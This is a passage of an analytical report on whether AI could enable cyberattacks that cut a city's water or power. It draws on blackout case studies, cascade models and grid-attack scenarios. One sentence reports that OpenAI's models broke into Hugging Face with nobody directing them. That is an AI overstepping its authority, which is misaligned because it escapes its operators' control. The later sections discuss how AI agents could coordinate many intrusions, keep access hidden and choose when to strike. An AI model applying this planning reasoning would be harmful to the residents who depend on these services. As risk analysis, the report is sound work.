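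A test by another company, Finite State, supports the same conclusion. An AI system examined the software of a refrigeration controller without any hints and found two of three known flaws within hours, according to Security Buzz's *AI Finds Refrigeration Flaws in Hours as Known Vulnerabilities Leave Supermarkets Exposed* (2026). Finite State confirmed one of the flaws in a laboratory but did not carry out a complete remote attack. There is no evidence that the French attackers used either flaw.

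Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, tested AI on something closer to a working plant. In the summer of 2025 they had Claude Sonnet 4 attack a physical and digital model of a water treatment works to show defenders its weak points. The laboratory estimates that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When one of the tools failed, Claude used a different technique to get the same result.

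This saved a lot of time, but the researchers had built the tools for Claude and chosen the attacks. Anthropic does not give a success rate or describe what happened to the water in the model. The failed step that Claude worked around involved a Windows security feature, so the workaround shows skill with office software more than with water treatment. The laboratory also had a replica to practise on. Most attackers would have to experiment on the real plant, where a mistake can set off an alarm or, as in the Forescout trial, destroy the device they are trying to control.

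### How long plant knowledge will protect a city

Many specialists think attacks on machinery are rare because few attackers understand the machinery. Help Net Security supports this view by comparing the attack on the Israeli food producer with ZionSiphon, malicious software designed to raise chlorine levels and water pressure at Israeli water plants. ZionSiphon could spread by USB stick, but the function meant to change the chlorine and pressure only added some text to a file. Help Net Security attributes the difference between the wrecked compressors and the failed software entirely to knowledge of the industry.

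That conclusion is a little too strong. ZionSiphon also had an ordinary programming error that made it delete itself before reaching its target, and current language models are good at finding such errors. Some past attacks may have failed because of problems that AI can now fix, even without knowledge of water chlorination.

Language models have some knowledge of industrial subjects such as chlorine. Much of what Help Net Security means by knowledge of an industry is in textbooks and manuals, including how a compressor works and what an industrial gateway is for. Language models are trained on a great deal of this material, and Claude recognised the gateway at Monterrey without help from the attacker. Cary and Cebul expected in 2020 that machine learning would make good attackers better but would not help unskilled ones. They had in mind models that learn how one industrial process behaves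 from its own data, which only a capable group could collect and use. A language model could also help unskilled attackers by explaining the equipment to them.

Other knowledge is specific to one site, such as which output runs which pump, or what the crew changed last winter after a valve stuck. Cary and Cebul point out that two factories making the same product can have very different control systems. An attacker has to collect this information from inside the network. AI can speed up the work by reading stolen files, but at old plants many of these details tend not to be written down.

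The need for plant knowledge protects some kinds of equipment more than others. A large waterworks has many local peculiarities, whereas a supermarket freezer is much like the one in the next town, and its controller has a standard function that can be used to ruin the food. For simple, widely sold devices like this, a lack of plant knowledge was never much of a barrier, with or without AI. A city has many such devices in shops, flats and small pumping stations.

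How much an attacker needs to know about an industrial process also depends on what they want to do. An attacker who doesn't understand the process has a reasonable chance of stopping something, especially if the safety system reacts by shutting the plant down, but a poor chance of causing a particular kind of damage. So if AI spreads knowledge of industrial processes, it should make the most difference to attacks that damage equipment. These have been the rarest attacks, and their effects take the longest to repair.

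Physical limits still apply when an attacker knows about them. An attacker cannot close a pipe's relief valve over a network, and a full tank lasts just as long however skilled the attacker is. But a skilled attacker can look for a pipe without a relief valve, or wait until the tank is low.

The earlier invented example assumed that an attacker inside the control equipment had a 0.2 chance of stopping the flow of water, with or without AI. That now looks doubtful as a general assumption. If AI raised the chance to 0.4, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would double, from 0.00144 to 0.00288. The chance of a physical effect after access also varies by target. It was probably close to 1 for the French refrigerators without any AI, but it might be well below 0.2, even with AI, at a waterworks with experienced crews and mechanical safeguards.

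## How one failure spreads through a city

Stopping one pump leaves one district short of water. To leave most of a city without water for a day, an attacker has to stop pumps at many stations or set off a cascade, in which each failure helps cause the next. Accidents have set off some very large cascades, so the possibility should be taken seriously. How far a failure spreads depends on what each service needs from the others and how long it can run without them.

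### Four kinds of dependency

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the ways one service depends on another into four kinds. A physical dependency is a need for something another service produces, as a water pump needs electricity. A cyber dependency is a need for data, as a control room needs a phone or radio link to read the level in a distant tank. A geographic dependency comes from being in the same place, so a burst water main can flood the power cables under the same street. A logical dependency is any other link, and usually works through people's decisions. If the metro stops, commuters get into their cars, and ambulances get stuck in traffic.

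Petit and Lewis (2016) complain in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* that analysts rarely include logical dependencies. These include people's reactions, which are hard to measure but can use up the reserves a city needs. During the Spanish blackout of April 2025, residents of Terrassa, near Barcelona, bought every generator in the shops, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan news site. That would leave none for a clinic or pumping station that needed to buy one.

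Two systems can also depend on each other. Power companies use telecoms to control the grid, and phone masts need electricity, so a failure in either system can weaken the other.

### The first hour, day and week of a power cut

Nearly everything in a city needs electricity, so a power cut is the usual example of one failure causing others. The best recent evidence comes from the blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power at 12:33 Spanish time.

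In the Iberian blackout, services with no backup power stopped at once. Trains and metros halted and traffic lights went dark, causing accidents, according to PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*. (Failed traffic lights can also stall driverless cars.) Emergency crews had to free people trapped in lifts. Officials also had little information. In the timeline in *When the lights went out*, Portugal's civil protection authority contacted the grid operator after 14 minutes, and the authorities took 31 minutes to learn that the blackout covered the whole peninsula and might last 24 hours.

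Phone service failed more gradually, as batteries ran out. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) traced this in Portugal using signal data from people's phones. The smallest masts had no backup and shut down immediately. Home internet had failed too, so people switched to the mobile networks just as the operators were trying to save power. Within two hours, more than 10% of users had no service, and by the evening more than a third had none.

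The differences between companies were large. At the worst point, about 16% of customers had no signal at MEO, which had plenty of batteries, compared with almost 70% at Vodafone and over 90% at DIGI, a newer network concentrated in cities. DIGI's service stayed down for more than a day, which Kehoe thinks may be because central equipment in Lisbon also failed. All these companies faced the same power cut, so much of the difference came from how they had prepared.

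Euronews (2025) reported that people could not pay without cash during the blackout in Spain. A card terminal may have its own battery, but it needs a phone or internet connection to reach the bank. Hospitals switched to generators and postponed non-urgent treatment. Spanish water companies reported interruptions and low pressure, and Bluefield Research's *Spain's Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025) found that their recovery times depended on their backup systems. The top floors of a tall building can lose water within minutes if its booster pump stops, even when the city's tanks are full.

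The table gives typical reserves. Most of the figures are rough, because they vary a good deal between countries and buildings.

| Service | What keeps it running | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts and home internet | Usually nothing | Stops at once |
| Traffic lights | Batteries at some junctions | From no time to several hours |
| Phone masts | Batteries, sometimes a generator | From no time to about eight hours on batteries |
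| Card payments | The terminal's battery | Until the phone or internet connection fails |
| Tap water | Tanks, and generators at some pumps | Several hours to about a day |
| Data centres | Batteries, then generators | At least 12 hours under an industry standard |
| Hospitals | Generators | Often one to several days |

In a power cut, phones tend to fail before the water supply does. That makes recovery harder, because repair crews need phones to coordinate their work and residents need them to find out whether to save water. A three-hour cut may therefore be a nuisance, while a ten-hour cut leaves people without the means to organise a response.

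The 12-hour fuel standard for data centres comes from *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the internet depends on the power grid. Spain's grid took 16 hours to return, so a data centre running at full load with only the required fuel and no deliveries would have shut down four hours before power came back. The data centres in Spain and Portugal stayed in operation, but traffic at four major internet exchanges, where networks pass data to each other, still fell by 33–70%, presumably because so many homes and offices had no power.

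After the first day of a blackout, fuel becomes the main problem. Hospitals, data centres and pumping stations planned their backup power separately, but now they all need diesel at the same time. Fuel depots need electricity to pump it, and delivery drivers need passable roads and some way to receive orders. Sewage can back up where pumps have stopped, and shops run out of food that does not need a fridge. Spain and Portugal had their power back before most of this could happen, so their blackout is weak evidence about what a week-long one would do.

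The 2025 Iberian blackout probably killed far more people than officials first counted. They confirmed eight deaths, half of them from causes such as generator fumes and fires. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had about 167 more deaths on the day of the blackout and the next two days than it would have had without one, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of these extra deaths. Portugal had no clear increase. Over a full week, the Spanish increase was no longer distinguishable from chance, possibly because the blackout hastened some very frail people's deaths by only a few days.

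### The inoperability model

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, proposed a simple way to calculate how a loss spreads. They adapted the economist Wassily Leontief's method for tracing how a change in one industry affects the others. Their inoperability model is

q = Aq + c

Here *q* lists the share of each service lost, from 0 for normal service to 1 for no service. The initial damage is *c*, and *A* is a table of how much each service depends on the others. If water's dependence on power is 0.5, the city loses half its water when it loses all its power, and a twentieth of its water when it loses a tenth of its power.

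Suppose a fault cuts off 30% of a city's power. Power depends on telecoms by 0.1, telecoms on power by 0.6, and water on power by 0.5 and on telecoms by 0.2 (all invented numbers). The losses are then

power = 0.3 + 0.1 × telecoms

telecoms = 0.6 × power

water = 0.5 × power + 0.2 × telecoms

Substituting the second equation into the first gives power = 0.3 + 0.06 × power, so the power loss is 0.3 ÷ 0.94, or about 32%. The city also loses about 19% of its telecoms and 20% of its water, although the original fault was in neither system.

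Calculating the losses in rounds gives the same answer. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) describes this form of the model. The 30% power loss first cuts telecoms by 18% and water by 15%. The telecoms loss then raises the power loss to 31.8% and the water loss to 18.6%. Each round adds less than the one before, and the totals settle.

In this example, the feedback between power and telecoms adds two percentage points to the power loss, because the grid depends little on telecoms. If that dependence were 0.8 instead of 0.1, the city would lose 58% of its power, 35% of its telecoms and 36% of its water. So a city can contain a failure much better if its power company can run the grid for a while without telecoms.

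The model leaves out a lot, most importantly time and backups. With a full tank, the water supply barely depends on power in the first hour of an outage, but it depends on power almost entirely once the tank is empty. A single figure of 0.5 describes neither case. The model also averages over the city, so a 20% loss of water could mean slightly low pressure everywhere or dry taps for one resident in five. The loss could last an hour or a month.

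A later version adds recovery. *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia* gives it as

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[Aq(t) + c(t) − q(t)]

where *t* counts time steps and *K* sets how quickly each service adjusts. If a service has lost 40%, depends on no other, and has had its fault repaired, a *K* of 0.5 per hour brings the loss down to 20% after one hour and 10% after two. This is more realistic, but the losses still change smoothly. Phone masts with four-hour batteries work for four hours and then go off together.

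The numbers in *A* are also hard to obtain. Economists often derive them from records of what industries buy from each other, as in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage Macroeconomic* (2025). But a company's spending on a service can be a poor guide to how much it depends on that service. A water company may spend a modest part of its budget on electricity but be unable to pump anything without it.

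### Do linked networks collapse?

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) describes a more alarming model from network theory. It has two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and either one fails if its partner fails or if it is cut off from the main cluster of its own network.

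Suppose some power stations fail at random. This cuts other stations off from the main cluster, so they fail too. The computers they power then shut down, which breaks up the computer network and disables more stations. Failures keep spreading between the two networks until they stop or nothing is left working.

Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how much damage makes linked networks collapse. If the links in a network are random and each node (a station or computer) has an average of *k* links, a single network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial damage. For two linked networks, the threshold is 2.4554/*k*. With four links per node, the thresholds are 25% and about 61%. The linked pair therefore collapses once about 39% of the nodes fail, while a single network with that much damage would still have about 54% of its nodes connected and working.

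The collapse is also abrupt. In the linked pair, about 31% of the nodes still work just before the damage reaches the threshold, and almost none just after, whereas a single network shrinks steadily towards nothing as the damage grows. This suggests that a city could withstand one attack well but collapse under a slightly larger one.

Failures spread differently in a power grid. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, point out that when a power line fails, its current moves to other lines according to the laws of physics, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Operators can also use the grid's links to the communications network to detect an overload and reduce supply or demand before the line fails.

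Korkali and colleagues tested this on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They linked it to a similar communications network, made 5% of the nodes fail at random, and varied the number of links between the networks. In one version, batteries kept all the communications equipment working. In another, equipment became more likely to fail as its area lost more power. In both versions, more links made the grid safer, which is the opposite of what the simpler model predicts. More links made the grid less safe only in a third version, in which a power station stopped as soon as its communications failed. Korkali and colleagues consider this version unrealistic, because engineers try to avoid such designs.

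They seem to have the better argument about ordinary failures, but their control centre receives correct data and picks the best response. None of their three versions covers an intruder, who could send false readings or harmful commands over links that still work. They also recognise that cascades can do harm, since without the helpful links their grid was considerably more fragile than a simple network model would predict.

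Shreedhar and colleagues mapped the likely connections between Europe's real substations and 552 buildings that house internet exchange equipment. In their simulation, losing the most central 5% of substations directly cut power to only 0.1% of the exchange sites. After the grid split into separate islands, the share without power rose to between 9% and 52%. The range is wide because nobody can know in advance which islands would have enough generation to keep running.

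They also found that internet traffic mostly reroutes to nearby sites, which often draw on the same grid, so the same event can disable both a site and its backup. When they simulated the loss of four metropolitan areas together, up to 40% of the monitored addresses in one area switched to another of the four.

### How the Iberian grid failed

In the blackout of April 2025, the cascade of failures began inside the power grid and took less than half a minute. Most of the phone masts ran out of battery long after the grid had collapsed.

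The problem on the Spanish grid was excessive voltage. Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further and caused more disconnections. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts followed in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

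The automatic defences made no difference. They cut off customers when there is too little generation, but this reduces the power that lines carry, which tends to raise the voltage. Operators had to switch on Spain's voltage-lowering equipment by hand. About 58% of its capacity was already connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Many generators also had protection settings that did not meet the rules or did not suit the grid, so protection meant for individual machines helped to bring down the whole system, much as a safety system can stop a waterworks.

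ENTSO-E found that a combination of causes led to the blackout in Spain, and it did not list AI among them. *Blackout in Spain* reports that Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, ruled out a cyberattack the day after the blackout.

About 55 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia had it back by about 17:00, and Spain had restored 99% of demand by 07:00 the next morning. If each person was without power for ten hours, the total was 550 million person-hours, about a thirtieth of the total for GovAI's week-long American blackout. Most cities had power again within a day, so even Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years mostly didn't last long enough for citywide disruption.

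### One faulty update, millions of computers

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 spread differently, through an update that CrowdStrike sent to its security software, which companies install on their office computers and servers. The update did not match the software, so the software tried to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mistake. Neither an attacker nor AI was responsible.

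Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows, but the affected customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that were already crashing every time they started, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Most were working again within about ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up.

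The computers failed together because they ran the same software. Most of them did not depend on each other, so this was mainly what engineers call a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. Separate ownership gives little protection against such failures, as with the French refrigerators. A rushed security patch could have the same effect as CrowdStrike's update.

Still, no large city is known to have lost power or water because of the CrowdStrike failure. It mostly hit ordinary Windows computers, not the controllers that run pumps and breakers, so it spread very widely through businesses but had little effect on machinery.

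### The router that grounded American flights

On 13 November 2026 one installation job stopped departures across the United States. A technician from the contractor L3Harris was connecting a router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a change from copper to fibre-optic lines. An attempt in October had failed. This time the fibre line had a fault the technician did not know about. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that the technician forced the change through. That set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line.

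Older equipment elsewhere in the network became unstable after it began receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The problem reached 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, and at times affected both their main and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026). L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new router, believes it worked as the installer had configured it.

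Controllers never completely lost radio or radar, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*. The FAA stopped departures because it could no longer rely on its equipment. This sensible decision to put safety ahead of service was the last link in the cascade, a logical link in Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's terms.

The stop lasted from 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, but recovery took days. Planes and crews were in the wrong cities, and legal limits on working hours kept many crews from flying late into the night (Chicago Crusader, *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown*, 2026). Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, affecting over 1.5 million passengers, according to Reuters figures in Travel Noire (2026). The inoperability model would not capture this slow recovery,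 because the network that caused the cancellations was already working again.

Some people speculated that AI was involved, because the FAA had recently begun introducing an AI tool for managing air traffic. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said neither an AI scheduling tool nor a cyberattack was to blame, according to The Straits Times' *Thousands of US flights cancelled, delayed as air travel system recovers from*.

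### Why an accident is not a plan

These accidents show that someone can cause enormous disruption without understanding the system. The technician in Arkansas had no idea that a router could ground the country's flights. An attacker, or an AI agent trying commands on a network, might also cause far more disruption than intended. That weakens the argument that a city is safe because few people know how its services depend on each other.

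But nearly all small failures stop where they start. Spreading seems more common than it is because we hear about the failures that spread. The same type of router had been installed in the FAA's network at least 68 times before without trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times. The failure required a faulty line, a forced installation and a hidden weakness in the network. Spain's grid also normally survives the loss of a generator. An attacker who needs most of a city to lose its water on a particular day cannot rely on such conditions coinciding.

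Accidents also expose weaknesses that operators can then fix. After the grounding, the FAA switched off the same function on more than 60 other routers, so an attacker who tried to copy the accident would probably fail.

In other ways, an attack may be more dangerous than an accident. An attacker can choose a cold evening when demand is high, or disable the backup first. The crews who restored the Iberian grid had nobody working against them. If an attacker had caused the same collapse and had still been inside the control systems, the crews would have had to decide which readings to trust, and the recovery would probably have taken longer than the 16 hours it did.

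The invented example of a five-step attack used a 0.1 chance that a failure would spread to most of the city. That may be too high for a water network whose districts have their own tanks and pumps, so that a stopped pump in one has little effect on the next. It is probably too low if an attacker takes over something every station shares, such as a contractor's remote connection or the software that updates all the controllers. AI could help an attacker find such a weakness, but these accidents don't show how much, because AI played no part in any of them.

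## Keeping a large area without service: scale, organisation and motive

The Spanish grid collapsed in less than half a minute, and engineers had it running again 16 hours later. To keep a region without power for a week, an attacker would have to cause a similar collapse and then stop engineers from restoring service. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines what this would take and how much AI would help.

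GovAI starts with a threshold of $100 billion in damage and estimates that a week-long blackout affecting about 100 million people would cause that much. AI developers use thresholds like this to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need expensive safeguards.

Attackers could try to keep a large area without service by physically damaging critical equipment, or by triggering a cascading blackout and then sustaining it. GovAI did not find a single narrow technical skill that decides whether either approach would work. The limit seems to be operational capacity, because attackers would have to combine many different abilities to attack dozens to hundreds of targets. This makes the danger hard to measure with a single test of a model.

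### From Ukraine to 100 million people

The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of lost service. The blackout in GovAI's scenario would cause 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many. The units differ, because a customer is one metered connection, usually a household or a business. If each Ukrainian customer represented 2.5 people, the attack caused about 3.4 million person-hours of lost service, and the ratio falls to about 5,000. GovAI describes its scenario as four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid, which is about right in either unit.

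| Outage | Person-hours | Multiple of Ukraine, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 3.4 million | 1 |
| A city of one million people for one day | 24 million | 7 |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (an accident) | 550 million | 160 |
| GovAI's scenario | 16.8 billion | 5,000 |

An outage only seven times the size of the Ukrainian one would cut off a city of a million people for a day. There is therefore reason to worry about an outage on that scale even if GovAI is right that the $100 billion attack is remote.

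GovAI does not think the $100 billion scenario justifies expensive safeguards designed specifically for it. An AI system that let unskilled attackers black out 100 million people would probably also pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them in peacetime, so it is unclear how much AI would change. GovAI suggests $10 billion may be a more useful threshold, because attacks of that size look qualitatively easier.

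GovAI's figures imply a cost of about $6 per person for each hour without power. At that rate, a week without power for ten million people would cause about $10 billion of damage. Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid* puts the cost of the 2003 blackout in north-eastern America, which affected 50 million people, at $4–10 billion. The lower threshold is therefore close to what an accidental blackout has already cost. The conversion is crude, because an hour without power probably costs more once food has spoiled and generators have run out of fuel.

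### What carries Lloyd's estimate

The best-known estimate of a larger disaster is *Business Blackout* (2015), which the insurance market Lloyd's produced with the University of Cambridge. Its fictional scenario doesn't involve AI. An unidentified group hires hackers, who spend many months getting malicious software into more than 100 power station control rooms. In July, they damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. The region loses about 18,000 megawatts, roughly a tenth of its generating capacity, and the grid collapses, cutting power to some 93 million people. Power returns to about half the area within three days, but parts of New York wait up to two weeks.

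Lloyd's calculated three versions:

| Version | Generators damaged | Average time without power | Direct losses | Loss to the US economy over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Middle | 50 | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The mildest and middle versions have the same number of damaged generators, though the damage is somewhat worse in the middle one. Losses more than double in the middle version because the power comes back more slowly. Direct losses are about $7 per person-hour in all three versions, so their total depends almost entirely on the assumed length of the outage. The middle version is close to GovAI's scenario in size, at 18 billion person-hours.

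In Lloyd's scenario, the outage lasts so long largely because the power companies don't know what wrecked the 50 generators, so they keep healthy ones disconnected for fear of losing them too. Lloyd's also assumes that several companies notice strange traffic on their networks beforehand and don't tell each other.

To estimate economic losses, Lloyd's also assumes that an area without power exports nothing and that its consumption and labour productivity fall by half. In the mildest version, 29.5% of Americans are without power for 3.8 days of a 91-day quarter, so national consumption falls by 0.295 × (3.8 ÷ 91) × 0.5, or about 0.6%, for that quarter. Lloyd's then adds a drop in confidence of 5–20%, depending on the version. The five-year totals are at least four times the direct losses.

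Past blackouts give some reason to think the scenario's outage is unrealistically long. Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) compared it with five earlier outages in New York, which were equivalent to the whole city losing power for 0.3 to 2.8 days. Even the scenario's mildest version lasts longer than the worst of these, and it affects 93 million people rather than eight million.

The historical data behind the scenario are also unreliable. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015) lists a 2012 thunderstorm as knocking out 330,000 megawatts in one of the two regions attacked, although peak demand in both regions together was 194,000. Errors like this make it hard to trust Lloyd's estimates of how often very large outages occur.

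Critics disagree about whether the recovery time is too short or too long. Control Global's *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report* considers it very unlikely that the grid would be available within a week, or even a few weeks, if 50 generators were damaged. But *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a forum post from a two-week research project, finds it very plausible that operators could replace the lost output within 24 hours from reserves and undamaged plants. The region would still have about nine-tenths of its generating capacity, which should be enough for most customers outside the hottest hours. The post therefore seems more accurate about the equipment, and a long outage would depend more on whether operators were willing to risk using the remaining generators.

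Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis (2018), in *Quantifying Improbability*, tested a different part of the scenario, using a list of 244 real power plants. In one version, the simulated attackers could get into any plant they tried, but they chose plants at random and could damage only 50 generators. They removed enough capacity in about 7% of runs, which fits Lloyd's own description of the attack as improbable but possible. With slightly more skill or fewer restrictions, the attackers succeeded much more often, while small improvements in defence made success much less likely. Lee and colleagues ignored the risk of detection and assumed that losing 18,000 megawatts would start a cascade.

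Models of the cascade may be unrealistic. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon say that much of the work on grid attacks uses artificial or outdated networks that don't reflect how resilient real grids are. They also point out that most studies assume normal conditions, although a grid may be most vulnerable when it is already under stress.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need outside electricity to start, because they have pumps, fans and control systems to run. After a complete collapse of the grid, operators begin with the few stations that can start alone, such as some hydroelectric dams. They use these to energise a line to another station, which can then start. They build small working sections of the grid, called islands, and reconnect customers in blocks. They have to keep supply and demand almost equal throughout, because connecting too many homes at once can make an island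 collapse again.

Before operators join two islands, they have to match the voltage and the timing of the alternating current on both sides. Power from a neighbouring grid speeds up restoration, as power from France and Morocco did for Spain. If nothing is broken, operators can usually reverse a cascading blackout within 24 hours, according to *Electric Grid Cyberattack*.

Damage to large transformers could prolong a disruption for months. These transformers connect long-distance, high-voltage lines to the lower-voltage networks that supply cities. The biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build them to order for a particular site. Replacing one takes months, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that it can take years. Operators can normally send power around a single failed transformer, because they plan for the loss of any one component. If a city lost several at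 once, operators could restart the grid but could not deliver enough power, so residents would probably get electricity for a few hours at a time.

Destroying such equipment is much harder than switching it off. In a 2007 test, American government engineers wrecked a generator using only commands to its circuit breaker, but they had first turned off all its protective equipment. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* reports that Dragos questions whether the method would work outside a controlled test.

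An attacker who does no lasting damage has to keep undoing the repairs to keep the power off. Ukrainian crews restored the power by hand in 2015, but Knake reports that most experts expect a switch to manual operation to be difficult on a grid as complex as the American one, and that some newer equipment may not allow it at all.

The layout of the grid also affects how many targets an attacker needs. The continental United States has three largely separate grids and more than 7,000 power stations, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, argues that solar panels and batteries will make a blackout harder to cause by greatly increasing the number of targets. But this helps only if an attacker has to break into the devices separately, and many of them connect to the internet, where one company may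 control thousands. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher, writes in Georgia Tech's *Hacking the Grid* that taking over a fairly small share of the devices that connect home solar panels could destabilise local networks.

In 2019 GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that regulators had not considered a coordinated attack on scattered targets when they decided which facilities must meet the full security standards.

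### Agents in place of a team

If organisation limits the largest attacks, AI agents working in parallel might remove that limit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a shortage of skilled labour has been the main constraint on the number of attacks, and that AI is removing this constraint. AISI's hardest test supports this for breaking into office networks. A hundred runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's, at $168 each, would cost about $17,000, and most would finish within a day if run in parallel. Networks where somebody responds to alarms should be harder to break into. Still, a state that once needed a hundred specialists for this part of the work might now need only a few.

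Agents could do much of the coordination as well. They can read stolen network diagrams, track the progress of each intrusion, adapt tools to each site and report to a planning agent. People in a large team must keep briefing each other, and any of them may reveal the plan. The attackers in Lloyd's scenario reduce that risk by hiring programmers who have little idea what they are working on.

Hackers have already tried this on a smaller scale. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate a campaign of attacks. Anthropic counted about thirty targets. The hackers got into a few of them, and people still made the main decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them to. This makes out of date an earlier report, covered in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable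 end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, which stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish.

To black out a region, an attacker must compromise enough of the right targets there at the same time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attacks with a low success rate can still be profitable if attempts are cheap enough. This suits a thief, who can rob whichever companies turn out to be vulnerable, more than it suits an attacker who needs a particular set of targets.

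Suppose that an attacker has prepared attacks on 100 sites and needs to knock out at least 50 of them, and that the outcome at each site is independent of the others. If the chance of knocking out each site is 40%, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of success. If AI raises the chance at each site to 60%, the whole attack has about a 98% chance. In this simple model, a moderate gain in reliability at each site can therefore make a very unlikely attack very likely to succeed. Lee and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their simulation.

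The need for secrecy works against the attacker in the same way. If each of 100 intrusions has a 2% chance of discovery, there is an 87% chance that someone discovers at least one. One discovery could ruin the plan, because other companies can then search their networks for the same traces. A hundred copies of one model might also make the same mistakes and leave similar traces. Newer models may not solve this, since in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection.

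More agents don't help much with testing either, because the attacker lacks equipment to practise on. Unlike a wealthy state, most groups cannot build a replica of a substation's protective devices. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats money as a limit separate from skill, because it determines whether an attacker can buy things such as laboratory access, computing power and staff.

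The attacker also has to keep every intrusion working until the chosen day, ideally one when demand is high and the grid has little spare capacity. Meanwhile, the companies replace computers, change passwords and install updates, any of which can cut off the attacker's access. Agents seem well suited to the dull work of regaining access at a hundred sites, though each attempt is another chance to be caught.

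Once the power fails, the power companies will start disconnecting their networks and sending out crews. AI agents that have lost their connection cannot interfere with the repair, however many copies there are. To prolong the outage, the attacker must already have done lasting damage, left harmful instructions in the equipment, or made operators too uncertain to reconnect. In Lloyd's scenario, the outage lasts mainly because of this uncertainty.

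Agents can probably already replace much of the labour in GovAI's scenario, especially in breaking into office networks. They are less able to replace the test equipment or keep a large operation secret, and they may be unable to stop a crew from restoring service with hand tools. An attack on a single city may need to target only one power company and a handful of important substations. A capable state could already do that without a huge team, so AI's ability to run a hundred intrusions at once matters less in that case.

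### Who would want to do it

#### States in peacetime

The states most able to cause a long blackout have strong reasons not to. Knake expects the American public would demand a forceful, probably military, response to a large attack on the grid. The officials in RAND's exercise regarded an attack by China as an act of war.

States can prepare without attacking, however. In the campaign known as Volt Typhoon, which became public in 2023, Chinese hackers got into American infrastructure networks and stayed there quietly. Zonouz describes the aim as gaining the ability to disrupt communications and power in a future crisis, and does not mention any use of AI. In March 2026 Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior American energy official, said hackers had probably already got into the IT networks of critical infrastructure and were lying in wait. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to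 cyberattacks*, reports that Fitzsimmons was particularly worried about small utilities that supply military bases and have one person working on IT. AI could help a state maintain access to more networks of this kind, even if the state does not currently intend to use that access.

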